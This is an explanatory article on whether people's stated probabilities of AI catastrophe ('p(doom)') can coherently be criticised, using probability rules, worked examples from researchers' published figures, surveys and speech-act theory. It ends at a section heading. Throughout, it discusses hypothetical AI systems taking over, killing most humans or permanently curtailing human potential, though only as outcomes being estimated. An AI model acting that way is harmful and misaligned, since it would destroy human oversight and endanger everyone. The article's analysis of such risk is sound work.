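# Whether incoherence is a fair criticism of AI risk probabilities stated to express concern

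## Stated probabilities of AI catastrophe and the demand for coherence

Researchers, executives and critics of artificial intelligence (AI) often state a probability that it will end in catastrophe. In September 2026 one such estimate reached a far larger audience than usual. On September 8 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years training models there and at OpenAI, another leading AI company, and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend), replied that Coxon was correct: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger added a personal estimate of more than 10% within the next decade. As Axios reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), a third Anthropic researcher,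 Samuel Marks, wrote that human extinction or something similarly bad could come in the next few years, but Marks, like Coxon, gave no probability.

By September 10, Coxon's post had passed 150 million views, according to Fortune (2026). Axios noted in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* that many people treated Hubinger's reply as either a communications blunder or deliberate fear marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. Others took the words at face value, which made them angrier. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, read the posts as an admission that a company was building what its own staff considered a weapon of mass destruction. A smaller group objected to the number itself. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argued that a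 percentage from an alignment lead sounds like an expert estimate though no data or model supports it, and that people can give warnings without a percentage. Shendruk (2026) called the figure "a hunch with a percent sign" in *Stop trusting the extinction math*.

The wider public seems to have largely accepted the warnings. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which about two thirds of Americans saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and 26% thought that AI leaders' warnings were a marketing stunt. At the end of the same month, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned about a threat to human survival. Politico's poll measured how likely people think the disaster is, and Quinnipiac's measured how worried they are. The shares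 are close, but they do not show whether the same people hold both views, or whether anyone's worry follows from an estimate.

### The term p(doom) and the range of figures

A person's p(doom) is their stated probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. The programmer Tim Tyler was probably the first to use the term, in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning well under uncertainty. The suspicion that such a number might serve some purpose other than informing people is about as old as the term. In 2010, Tyler used it again on LessWrong while arguing that an organisation raising money to prevent doom had a motive to exaggerate the odds.

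For more than a decade, p(doom) remained slang within that community and among some AI researchers. It spread in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and two of the field's most honoured scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, began to warn the public. By December of that year, the New York Times was calling it a "morbid new statistic". Shendruk quotes the phrase to deny that p(doom) is a statistic.

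The figures in circulation cover nearly the whole scale.

| Speaker | Stated p(doom) | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Max Tegmark, physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute | over 90% | April 2025 |
| Geoffrey Irving, computer scientist, formerly of the UK's AI Security Institute | 50% | October 2026 |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 25% | September 2025 |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | 10–20% | August 2026 |
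| "15", the developer who founded the speech service 15.ai | under 1% | September 2026 |
| Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta | under 0.01% | April 2024 |

These people are not all estimating the same thing. Irving's 50% applies only if someone creates superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Amodei's 25% is the chance that things go "really, really badly", which might leave many people alive. The developer called 15 was talking about human extinction by 2100, and had already allowed for people stepping in to prevent it. In 2023 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has since joined OpenAI's board, gave several numbers at once, including two that a newspaper could report as Christiano's p(doom): about 50% that humanity will have irreversibly damaged its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and about 20% for an AI takeover.

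Group estimates are lower than those of the best-known individuals. AI researchers who answered a 2023 survey gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 14.4% for extinction, or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, within a century. Shendruk recounts that in a forecasting exercise that began in 2022 with 169 participants, specialists in existential risk gave the highest median for extinction by AI before 2100, at 4.75%.

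Several people who give these figures also say they are imprecise. Hinton told CNN in August 2026 that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess" (Scribner 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*). According to the same source, LeCun calls any estimate a wild guess and then ranks the danger well below nuclear war.

A figure can also change as other people repeat it. Hubinger wrote "more than 10%" for the next decade, without conditions. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, reported it as a 10% chance if proper safeguards are missing. Shendruk gave the deadline as 2030, which is close to Coxon's "end of the decade" and about six years earlier than Hubinger's. Small changes like these matter a good deal when someone checks one number against another.

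### Credence, coherence and three rules

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.1 in rain tomorrow thinks rain is unlikely but would not be astonished by it. A credence need not come from measurements, so Hinton's gut feeling is a credence if it is a degree of belief. Gold uses the same word for the figures he wants people to stop publishing.

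A set of probabilities is coherent if it follows the rules of probability, and incoherent otherwise. Probabilism is the view that a rational person's credences are coherent. Three rules cover the cases that come up with AI. Let A be the proposition that someone builds superhuman AI by 2036, and D the proposition that superhuman AI kills everyone by 2036.

1. The probabilities of a proposition and its negation sum to 1. A person at 0.4 on A must be at 0.6 on "not A".
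2. If D entails A, so that D cannot be true unless A is, then P(D) is at most P(A). A person at 0.4 on A can go no higher than 0.4 on D.
3. P(D and A) = P(A) × P(D given A), where "D given A" means D on the supposition that A is true. A person at 0.4 on A, and at 0.25 on D given A, must be at 0.1 on both together.

In this example "D and A" is the same as D, because D already includes building the AI. The third rule therefore ties a catastrophe figure to a timeline. Suppose for simplicity that only superhuman AI could kill everyone. Hubinger's "more than 10%" then requires a P(D given A) above 0.2 if P(A) is 0.5, and above 0.5 if P(A) is 0.2. If P(A) is 0.1 or less, P(D given A) would have to exceed 1, which is impossible. However, Hubinger's post gives no timeline, and a single probability between 0 and 1 for an uncertain event cannot be incoherent by itself, so a critic has to find a second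 number to compare it with.

Bengio's estimate from July 2023 is an example of such a check. He put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at about 20%, based on several inputs. Two of them were a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade and a better than 50% chance that AI, or people using it, would then turn the technology against humanity on a large scale. Multiplying these two gives more than 25%, but this is consistent with the 20% estimate if his other inputs accounted for the chance that such an attack would fail.

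Coherence is a modest standard because it applies only to one person's probabilities at one time and doesn't require evidence. Tegmark and LeCun can both be coherent while disagreeing about nearly everything. Someone who is 99% sure that the world will end on Tuesday is also coherent, with or without evidence, if they give a 1% probability to its surviving the day. Gold and Shendruk's complaint that the figures have no evidence behind them is therefore separate from the criticism that they are incoherent, and either can apply to a speaker without the other.

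### The criticism and the reply

The charge of incoherence usually concerns a probability of catastrophe that is inconsistent with the speaker's own AI timeline. For example, a researcher might tell one interviewer that there is a 30% chance that superhuman AI will kill everyone by 2036, and tell another that there is a 20% chance that anyone will have built it by then. Superhuman AI cannot kill everyone before it is built, so the first probability cannot coherently be higher than the second, whatever the facts about AI turn out to be.

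The criticism is attractive because the critic needs only the speaker's own words and some arithmetic, not expertise in machine learning or a rival forecast. It can also be used against people who dismiss the danger. Someone might put the chance of catastrophe by 2036 at 0.1%, the chance of superhuman AI by then at 50%, and the chance that such AI would kill everyone by the same date at 10%. By the third rule, the last two figures imply a 5% chance of catastrophe, fifty times the figure they gave.

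The critic has to copy the numbers correctly. Suppose a speaker gives superhuman AI a 5% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2036, and puts the chance of extinction by 2036 at just over 10%. These figures are consistent. But if the critic moves the extinction figure to 2030, as Shendruk did with Hubinger's, the speaker appears to contradict themselves.

Even if the 30% and the 20% do concern the same event and the same date, the researcher's defenders can still answer that the 30% was never a credence. A stated figure is the number a person says or writes, whatever their state of mind. It is a credence report if the speaker means it to tell others their credence, and an expressive figure if the speaker offers it to convey concern, allegiance or a point rather than to report a credence. On this defence, the researcher said "30%" to alarm people and "20%" to forecast, so the two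 figures no more need to cohere than the words "terrifying" and "probably some way off" do.

People on several sides of the argument read the numbers in roughly this way. Axios suggests that people inside an AI company can use a 10% p(doom) as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while outsiders hear a safety alarm, much as they would if Boeing's head of safety gave the same odds of catastrophe for its next aircraft. Some critics of the term see stating a p(doom) as a way to signal that one belongs among the people who take the subject seriously. If Anyone Builds It is the companion website to a book that argues for halting the development of superintelligence. Its page *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* says that the experts' numbers may be nowhere near reality and should be taken as reports of an emergency.

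None of this rules out that a particular speaker was reporting a credence. Hubinger's wording makes the defence hard to apply to him. People ordinarily use "I personally think" to introduce an opinion they hold, and he used "earnestly" to rule out the suspicion that nobody at Anthropic meant it. However, "more than 10%" gives a lower bound rather than a best estimate, and a person might choose a round lower bound because it is high enough to alarm anyone. But a lower bound can also report a credence somewhere above 0.1. The wording alone probably cannot settle whether he was reporting one.

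Whether a stated probability reports a belief matters because the two standard arguments for coherence are about beliefs. According to the Dutch book argument, a person with incoherent credences will accept a set of bets that together lose money however things turn out. According to the accuracy argument, every incoherent set of credences has a coherent rival that is closer to the truth in every possible outcome. A number chosen to frighten an audience may be neither the odds at which the speaker would bet nor an attempt to be accurate. The reply that the speaker was expressing concern therefore works only if the speaker was not reporting a credence and the rules of probability do not apply to what the speaker was doing instead. Even if both conditions hold, the reply does not address the effect on listeners who heard "10%" and believed it.

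## When two stated figures really conflict

To show that someone's figures are incoherent, a critic must first establish that the same person stated all of them at about the same date. The critic must also interpret each figure as the speaker meant it, with the same event, period and conditions. The figures then conflict only if no assignment of credences fits them all. Several well-known sets of AI figures look contradictory but fail one of these tests.

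To apply the last test, a critic can divide the future into possibilities that do not overlap and try to give each one a probability. The researcher in the earlier example gives a 30% chance that superhuman AI will kill everyone by 2036 and a 20% chance that anyone will have built it by then. There are three possibilities: nobody builds it by 2036, someone builds it and it kills everyone, or someone builds it and people survive. The last two must add up to 20%. Since extinction already has 30%, survival would need −10%, and no probability can be negative, so the figures conflict. But if the 30% was the chance of extinction given that someone builds the AI by 2036, the three possibilities get 80%, 6% and 14%, and the figures are consistent.

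Two figures are coherent if at least one assignment of probabilities fits both, even if the critic finds that assignment absurd. In August 2025 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, said on a podcast that his p(doom) was about 12% and that he put extinction by 2050 at 9% or more. One listener divided the second figure by the first and got a chance of at least 75% that everyone is dead by 2050 if AI does bring doom. The listener thought this much too high and offered 60% for doom and 10% for extinction by 2050, which implies 17%. Both pairs of figures are coherent, so the rules of probability cannot settle the disagreement, which is about how quickly and how completely AI would kill people.

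### Missing inputs and different events

Bengio's 20% from 2023 is coherent for a similar reason, as long as a large-scale attack on humanity with AI could fail to cause a catastrophe. He put the chance of human-level AI at 0.5 and the chance of such an attack, given that AI, somewhere above 0.5. Let r be the chance that the attack ends in catastrophe. If the chance of an attack is 0.6, then 0.5 × 0.6 × r = 0.2, so r is about 0.67. If it is 0.9, r is about 0.44. Any value above 0.5 gives a valid probability for r. If Bengio had said that any attack on that scale counts as a catastrophe, r would be 1 and the figures would conflict. But the gap would be only a few points if the attack was barely more likely than not, and he gave the total as "around, like, 20 per cent".

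More often, a critic has compared the probabilities of two different events. *Stop talking about p(doom)* (King, 2024) lists several meanings of the term, including the chance that AI kills everyone within five to ten years, the same chance over 80 to 200 years, and the chance that people die soon after someone builds superintelligence. A comment under the essay imagines Alice, who says 90%, and Bob, who says 5%. Both think that humanity will very probably lose control of its future and that AI will probably not kill everyone. They seem to disagree because Alice counts the loss of control as doom and Bob doesn't. A person who used "doom" in one sense in one interview and in the other sense in another would seem to contradict themselves for the same reason.

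Paul Christiano tried to prevent this in April 2023 by giving each event its own figure.

| Event | Christiano's probability |
|---|---|
| AI takes over | 22% |
| AI that humans build takes over | 15% |
| That AI does not take over, but smarter AI that it builds does so later | 7% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| Most humans die because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

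Christiano used "powerful AI" to mean AI that makes human labour obsolete. The 15% and the 7% add up to the 22%, and the 46% can be far higher because humanity could ruin its future without a takeover or mass death. Business Insider reported that Christiano saw a 10% to 20% chance of AI taking over and killing most humans. The table gives 11% for that outcome, so the report does not contradict the nearly 50% that other people quoted as his p(doom).

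Figures can cover different periods even in such a careful list. One reader divided the 11% by the 22% and concluded that a takeover would kill most humans half the time, but later noticed that the 11% covered only the first ten years after powerful AI, whereas the 22% had no deadline. If later takeovers that kill most people added another 3%, for example, the answer would rise from 50% to 64%. When another reader asked about the deadline, Christiano replied that nearly all the takeover risk fell within those ten years and that his views were not precise enough to distinguish the two periods.

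Conditional estimates caused more trouble. In the same discussion, Christiano put the chance of takeover by AI that humans build at 15% overall, and at about 50% if nobody makes any effort to avoid it. These figures don't contradict each other, because a conditional probability can be higher than the unconditional one. But the chance that nobody tries, times 0.5, cannot exceed 0.15, so he must think that chance is at most 30%, which seems easy to accept. Christiano also doubted that "no effort" described a clear possibility, partly because he found it hard to distinguish voluntary measures from government regulation.

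The complement rule can mislead a critic too. Another person who replied to Christiano gave 31% for doom, 36% for a good outcome, and the remaining 33% for futures that fit none of the reply's categories. A critic who applied the rule to the 31% might wrongly infer 69% for a good outcome.

Christiano warned that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without having learned anything new. He asked readers to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure. If his credence is fairly stable, these answers are rough estimates of it, and the differences between them show how imprecise they are. To show that he is incoherent, a critic therefore needs two answers that differ by more than this daily variation, or two conflicting answers from the same sitting.

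### A total that depends on the meaning of doom

A harder case is Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions*, a long list of probabilities published on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in June 2026. Alexander defines a point of no return, after which people could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity. He gives a 20% chance that the first AIs to pass this point will want to do so. If they do not eliminate humanity, he gives a 30% chance that they permanently curtail human potential in some other way, for example by serving a brutal regime. An unstoppable AI that wants to eliminate humanity will presumably do it, so the chance of either outcome is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.44.

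Further down the list, Alexander gives his overall p(doom) as 20%. If doom means that AI eliminates humanity, this is consistent with the first figure. But many people in the field also count a permanent loss of human potential as doom, and Alexander does not say whether he does.

On that broader meaning, he could still reach 20% if AI might never pass the point of no return, because 0.44 applies only if it does. The chance of ever passing it would have to be about 45%, but his timelines imply a higher chance. He gives a 75% chance that by 2045 there will be AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and a 75% chance that the point of no return follows within 50 years. If two propositions each have a probability of 0.75, the probability that both are true is at least 0.5, so he is committed to at least a 50% chance of passing the point by 2095. His probability of doom in the broad sense should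 therefore be at least 0.5 × 0.44 = 22%.

Alexander says that without a pause in AI development his real figure is a few points above 20%, so 22% would fit, but only if AI that has not passed the point by 2095 almost never passes it later. He also remarks that delaying a catastrophe does not lower p(doom), which suggests that later catastrophes count. If AI is 90% likely to pass the point eventually, the total p(doom) is about 40%.

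So the charge of incoherence fails on the narrow meaning and looks strong, though unproven, on the broad one. Alexander could settle it by saying whether the 30% counts. He concedes that he may be too attached to 20% because it sounds neither too high nor too low, which gives a critic some reason to ask.

### An argument in eleven steps

A conflict can survive every test and still go unnoticed, as it did in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (2025) by Liam Robins, who writes about AI on a personal blog. The podcast host Liron Shapira had listed eleven claims, at least one of which a person must accept to reject AI doom. They include "AGI isn't coming soon" (AGI is artificial general intelligence) and "Unaligned ASI will spare us" (ASI is superintelligence). Robins gave probabilities to most of the eleven and combined them in a flowchart, which yielded 30.63%.

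Robins then lowered the result for three reasons. Earlier predictions of humanity's doom had all failed, superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting contests) gave very low figures, and AI developers and officials did not seem alarmed. He gave these reasons "Bayes factors" of 0.75, 0.2 and 0.6. Multiplying his baseline of 30.63% by their product, 0.09, gave 2.76%. Eleven days later he had revised the baseline to about 37.5% and the result to 3.38%.

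The multiplication is a mistake. A Bayes factor is the probability of some evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. It multiplies the claim's odds, which are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A baseline of 30.63% gives odds of 0.3063 / 0.6937 = 0.44. Multiplying by 0.09 gives odds of 0.040, or a probability of 3.8%. Robins's baseline, three factors and conclusion, all stated in one post about one event, therefore cannot all be right. He justified the last factor by comparing how likely developers were to feel safe if AI was safe and if it was dangerous. That is what a Bayes factor measures, which counts against defending the factors as rough discounts.

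The error changed the answer by only one percentage point here. With a baseline of 90%, the error would be much larger, because the correct answer would be about 45% and Robins's method would give 8%. A commenter noticed part of the problem, pointing out that with these factors Robins's answer could never exceed 9%, whatever he thought about the eleven claims.

By August 2026, Robins had dropped the factors and called the method completely wrong (*My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, 2026). The steps now gave 42.22%. He weighted this at 40% and the superforecasters' median of 0.88% at 60%, which gave 17.42% (0.4 × 42.22 + 0.6 × 0.88). The 42.22% is his independent impression, which is what he would believe from his own reasoning alone. The 17.42% is his all-things-considered credence, which also gives weight to other people's opinions. Hinton has also given one figure of each kind. The two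 kinds of figure measure different things, so a critic who points out that they differ has not found a conflict.

### Changing one's mind

Robins went from 2.76% to 17.42% in fourteen months. The three rules of probability apply to credences held at one time, so this change doesn't violate them. But if people expect to learn from evidence in a reasonable way, their present credence should also equal the average of the credences they might have later, weighted by how likely each is.

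Suppose someone expects a safety report next month and thinks it equally likely to be alarming, which would put their credence in catastrophe at 0.4, or reassuring, which would put it at 0.1. Their credence today should be 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25. By the third rule, the two products are their credences in "catastrophe and an alarming report" and "catastrophe and a reassuring report", which add up to their credence in catastrophe. If they say 10% today, that figure doesn't account for the 50% chance they give to an alarming report.

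Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, used this principle in 2023 to explain why people became so much more worried each time a better model came out. In his example, someone is 80% sure that GPT-6, then a future model, will be frighteningly clever. If it is, they will put the probability of doom at 50%, and if not, at 10%. Their current probability should therefore be 42%. But the danger feels abstract in advance, so they guess that they would say only 20% if GPT-6 were frighteningly clever, which gives them a current probability of 18%.

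Carlsmith had made this mistake himself. In an earlier report he had put AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the arrival of the relevant kind of advanced AI by then at 65%. These figures are coherent and imply about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such AI arrived. But when Carlsmith imagined facing machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% chance would warrant. His 5% conflicted with a prediction about his own future credence, which no critic could have looked up because he had never published it.

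Carlsmith grants an exception to this principle. Someone with a fear of flying can expect to think a crash more likely once aboard, but should not raise their estimate beforehand. A current estimate has to match the average of the expected later ones only if the later estimate will be better informed. On AI, he trusts his future self more, because his future self will have seen the machines.

The principle also allows people to predict which way their credence will move. Carlsmith borrows an example from Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts. You are in a boat, 80% sure that there is a waterfall ahead and 10% sure that it would kill you if there is one, so your credence in dying is 8%. A mile downstream, you will pass a sign if there is no waterfall. You expect to see no sign, which would raise your credence to 10%. The 20% chance of seeing a sign, which would lower it to zero, balances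 the likely rise. Someone who thinks advanced AI is probable and probably harmless is in much the same position, and may well expect to become more worried for a while.

The larger a future rise in your credence, the less likely you can coherently think it is. If you give a chance p to your credence rising to x times its present value, the average of your future credences is at least p × x times your present one. That average must equal your present credence, so p cannot exceed 1/x. If LeCun's figure of under 0.01% is a credence, he must therefore think there is at most a 1% chance that it will ever reach 1%. Likewise, someone who is 99.99% certain of doom must think there is at most a 1% chance that they will ever drop to 99%.

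Robins's final figure is about five times the 3.38%. In June 2025 he should have given such a rise at most a 19% chance, so it should have surprised him, but it doesn't make him incoherent. Most of the rise did not come from evidence, since his new baseline of 42.22% would have produced only 3.8% under the old method. Shapira's notes on a debate with Robins also discuss a move from 3% to 8%, much of the way to the later figure, and both numbers came up in a single conversation. As Carlsmith says, people who find an error in their reasoning should change their figure by however much the error requires. He did not want the principle to hold anyone to an old number, and thought that a person who had said 0.1% last year and now believed 10% should just say "oops".

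### Figures from groups

Critics also find conflicts in surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. The survey also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and that forecast reached 50% in 2116.

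The 69-year gap looks absurd because an occupation seems to consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. But 1,714 people answered the question about tasks and a different random subset of 774 answered the question about occupations, so the gap does not show that any one of them held both views. Because the questions were assigned at random, the two groups probably had similar opinions, and many people who were asked about tasks would presumably have given a much later date if asked about occupations. Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers differ so much. The questions about occupations followed others about surgeons, truck drivers and particular jobs that might be the last to be automated, and only the questions about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

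How the question was asked also mattered. On the question about tasks, people given a probability and asked for the year reached 50% after 17 years, while those given a year and asked for the probability reached it after 34. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes how analysts then fit a curve to each person's few answers and combine the curves. Both steps involve judgement, so the published year may be one that no respondent gave.

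A group's median forecasts can be incoherent even when every member answers every question and is coherent. Suppose three forecasters assign probabilities to extinction, survival under AI control and survival under human control, which together cover every possibility. Each gives 80% to a different outcome and 10% to each of the other two. Each forecaster's probabilities sum to 100%, but the median for every outcome is 10%, so the medians sum to 30%.

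The questions about extinction show a similar pattern. The plainest version asked about extinction or similar disempowerment with no deadline, and the answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The version limited to the next century had the same median and a lower mean of 14.4%, as expected for a narrower event. Another version asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control advanced AI. This is also narrower than the plainest version, yet just over half of the people who received it answered 10% or more. As a group, then, respondents gave a higher figure for one cause of the catastrophe than for the catastrophe from any cause. People often find a more specific story easier to believe, and some individuals might well have made the same mistake if they had answered both versions, but the survey cannot identify them because no one did.

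Comparisons between surveys are weaker still. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% from the audience at a Harvard event, who answered a modified version of the plain question. These people had chosen to attend a talk on the subject, and they picked from ranges instead of writing a number. The organisers had also added the word "unimpeded" in brackets, which may have made the question conditional. The rise from 16.2% therefore doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

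AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024, but in October 2025 its *FAQ* still described the results as coming soon. A panel that answers the same question more than once is more useful here, because with individual answers a critic could at least compare each person's forecasts over time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a panel in which experts, superforecasters and members of the public give forecasts in successive waves. In 2026 the organisers repeated a question from the first wave, held in the summer of 2025.

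### Rounding and ranges

A speaker who says "10%" and rounds to the nearest ten could mean anything from 5% to 15%, so a critic has to check whether any values within such margins are consistent. Suppose someone gives 50% for superhuman AI by 2036, 30% for extinction by that date if it arrives, and 10% for extinction overall by that date. The first two multiply to 15%. With rounding, their product could be as low as 0.45 × 0.25, or about 11%, which is within the range that a rounded 10% covers.

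The conflict is less clear between the researcher's 30% and 20% in the opening example. The two figures are compatible only if both were rounded from exactly 25%, and then the researcher must be certain that the AI, once built, would kill everyone by 2036. Rounding cannot reconcile the figures of a person who dismisses the danger by giving 0.1% for catastrophe, but gives 50% for superhuman AI and 10% for catastrophe if it arrives. Even if the last two figures were rounded up from 45% and 5%, their product would be 2.25%, more than twenty times the stated 0.1%.

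Alexander explains how he rounds his own figures. He thinks a pause in AI development has a 40% chance of happening, and that his p(doom) is a few points above 20% without a pause and a few points below 20% once he allows for the chance of one. He rounds both to 20% because, he says, people get angry at figures like 18%. Taken literally, the rounded figures would mean that a pause makes no difference to the danger. If the unrounded figures are 22% and 18%, however, the chance of doom given a pause is 12%, since 0.6 × 22 + 0.4 × 12 = 18. Other speakers do not explain how they round, and if 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, as Axios suggests, a critic cannot know how wide a margin to allow.

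Some speakers give a range, as the alignment researcher Jan Leike did in 2023 when he put his p(doom) at 10–90%. A range is coherent with a person's other figures if at least one value in it fits them. Someone who gives 10–90% for extinction caused by superhuman AI by 2036, and 50% for superhuman AI arriving by then, has set the upper end too high, because extinction cannot be more likely than the AI that causes it. They can lower it to 50% and keep the rest. The figures would conflict outright only if they put the chance of superhuman AI by 2036 below 10%. A narrower range, such as 20–30%, would be much more likely to conflict with their other figures, but it would also give listeners much more information.

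Holden Karnofsky, the former head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is often listed as having a p(doom) of 10–90%. In 2022, while discussing what might happen if transformative AI arrived very soon, he wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover in that situation below 10% or above 90%. He was saying which estimates he found overconfident, and he gave no estimate of his own there for a critic to check.

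## Ways of stating a number without reporting a belief

A critic who finds two inconsistent figures still has to show that the speaker meant both as reports of their credence. A person can also say "10%" to warn people or to show which side they are on, and doing either sincerely may require a state of mind other than a credence of 10%.

### What makes an assertion or a warning sincere

Philosophers call asserting, promising, warning and apologising speech acts, because a person performs them by speaking. In *Speech Acts* (1969), the philosopher John Searle listed conditions for several of them. Someone who asserts a claim should have evidence for it and commits themselves to its truth. The sincerity condition is the state of mind a speaker must have for the act to be sincere, which for an assertion is belief. An engineer who asserts that a bridge is safe while believing it will fall has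 still made an assertion, but an insincere one.

A speaker reporting a credence is sincere if their credence is close to the number they state. Gold and Shendruk object that no data support Hubinger's 10%. This objection concerns Searle's separate condition that speakers have evidence for what they assert, which a sincere speaker can fail to meet.

According to Searle, someone giving a warning must believe that the event would be bad for the listener, and there must be some reason to expect it. Neither condition requires a particular probability, so a farmer can sincerely warn walkers that the river may flood without having a number in mind. But people often warn by asserting something. "That ladder is broken" warns someone about to climb it, and it is insincere if the speaker thinks the ladder is sound. So defending a p(doom) as a warning doesn't show that it wasn't also a credence report.

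According to the British philosopher Paul Grice, a speaker who exaggerates says something that both speaker and listener can see is false, in order to convey something weaker. "I've told you a million times" is sincere if the speaker has told you often. A football supporter who sings that their club is the greatest in the world is sincere if they are loyal to it, even if they know it is about to be relegated.

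One way to tell whether a stated number reports a belief is to add a denial of that belief and see if the result sounds contradictory. "There is a 10% chance of rain, but I'm nowhere near 10% confident of it" does, whereas "I've told you a million times, though I haven't counted" doesn't. Few interviewers test a p(doom) this way, so a critic usually has to rely on what else the speaker has said.

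The speaker's motive is a poor guide to whether a stated number reports a belief. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) lists several purposes of forecasts, including small talk, attention, reputation and better decisions. Harford retells a story from Carissa Véliz's book *Prophecy* about an astrologer whom King Louis XI of France had decided to execute. When Louis asked him to predict his own death, the astrologer said he would die three days before the king, which saved his life whether or not he believed the prediction. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, built a reputation by advertising the forecasts that came true, but he may well have believed every forecast when he made it. Similarly, an AI company might benefit from a frightening number that its employee believes.

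### Rough reports and independent impressions

Hinton has talked about the risk in so many interviews that his answers include several different speech acts. On the BBC's *Newsnight* in September 2026 he called a p(doom) of 10% "not unreasonable" but added, as Harford reports, that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". According to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), a Chinese news report on the interview, Hinton also thought it would be foolish to say only 1%. (The same report credits Coxon with Hubinger's "more than 10%", so a critic who relied on it could accuse the wrong person of incoherence.)

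These remarks are a coarse credence report. Hinton doesn't claim to know the figure, but he thinks some figures are too low. A critic could therefore test such a report by asking the speaker which numbers they would reject. Someone with a rough credence can usually name a few, and the critic can then hold them to the remaining range. If Hinton gave dangerous AI less than a 1% chance of arriving in the period he had in mind, that would conflict with what he told the BBC, but an 8% chance would not, because his 10% was too rough to exclude it.

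Rough figures can also be nearly consistent with each other. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports a talk in which Hinton gave a 20% chance of catastrophe within 20 years and called such numbers gut feelings. If his 10% on *Newsnight* was for the coming decade, as Hubinger's figure was, and the decade after is equally dangerous, the chance over both is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%, close to the 20% he gave in the talk.

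At an event held in June 2024 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Hinton gave two figures in one answer. He said he actually thought the risk was more than 50%, "but I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less". He said a plausible figure that "takes into account the opinions of everybody I know" was 10–20%. The first figure is his independent impression and the second is his all-things-considered credence. Both concern what he believes, and he would presumably use the second to decide how to bet.

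People quoting someone else's probability tend to choose the figure that suits them. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes Hinton's "more than 50 percent" without his sentence about other people's opinions, and *In partial defence of p(doom)*, a forum essay, cites his belief in that figure as a reason to take the arguments seriously. A listener can ask what number a speaker would give if they had never heard anyone else's opinion. If the answer differs from the original number, the original included some deference.

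Hinton seems to defer to others a great deal. If his own figure is 50% and he averages it with the 5% median from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, he must give his own figure about 11% of the weight to reach 10%, and about 33% to reach 20%. If the people he knows are more worried than the survey's respondents, he must be giving his own figure even less weight.

Critics can find contradictions where there are none if they confuse estimates based on someone's own reasoning with estimates that also take other people's views into account. Someone's own reasoning might give 70% for superhuman AI by 2040 and 50% for extinction caused by it by then. After listening to others, they might lower these to 30% and 15%. Each pair is coherent, but a critic who compares the 50% with the 30% could accuse them of thinking that extinction caused by superhuman AI is more likely than superhuman AI itself.

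In an extreme case of reporting an independent impression, a LessWrong contributor offered 100% as the number others should use when averaging opinions, to avoid counting the same opinion twice. Suppose one person guesses that a jar holds 1,000 beans. A second person, who was about to write 5,000, sees that guess and writes 3,000 as a compromise. The written guesses average 2,000 when the independent ones would have averaged 3,000, because the first guess has been counted twice. The contributor had tried and failed to tell a realistic story in which the development of superintelligence goes well without some mysterious breakthrough, and "in that sense" had a p(doom) of 100%.

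The same person conceded that 100% is not a valid probability, and felt much less doomed after allowing for their own ignorance. People can make that allowance without hearing anyone else's opinion, so the 100% looks more like the result of an exercise in which none of the good stories worked than an independent impression. It would also be a bad number to average. Nine people at 10% and one at 100% have an average of 19%. If they average the logarithms of their odds instead, as forecasters sometimes do, the one person at 100% brings the group's probability of doom to 100%.

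### Numbers given as warnings

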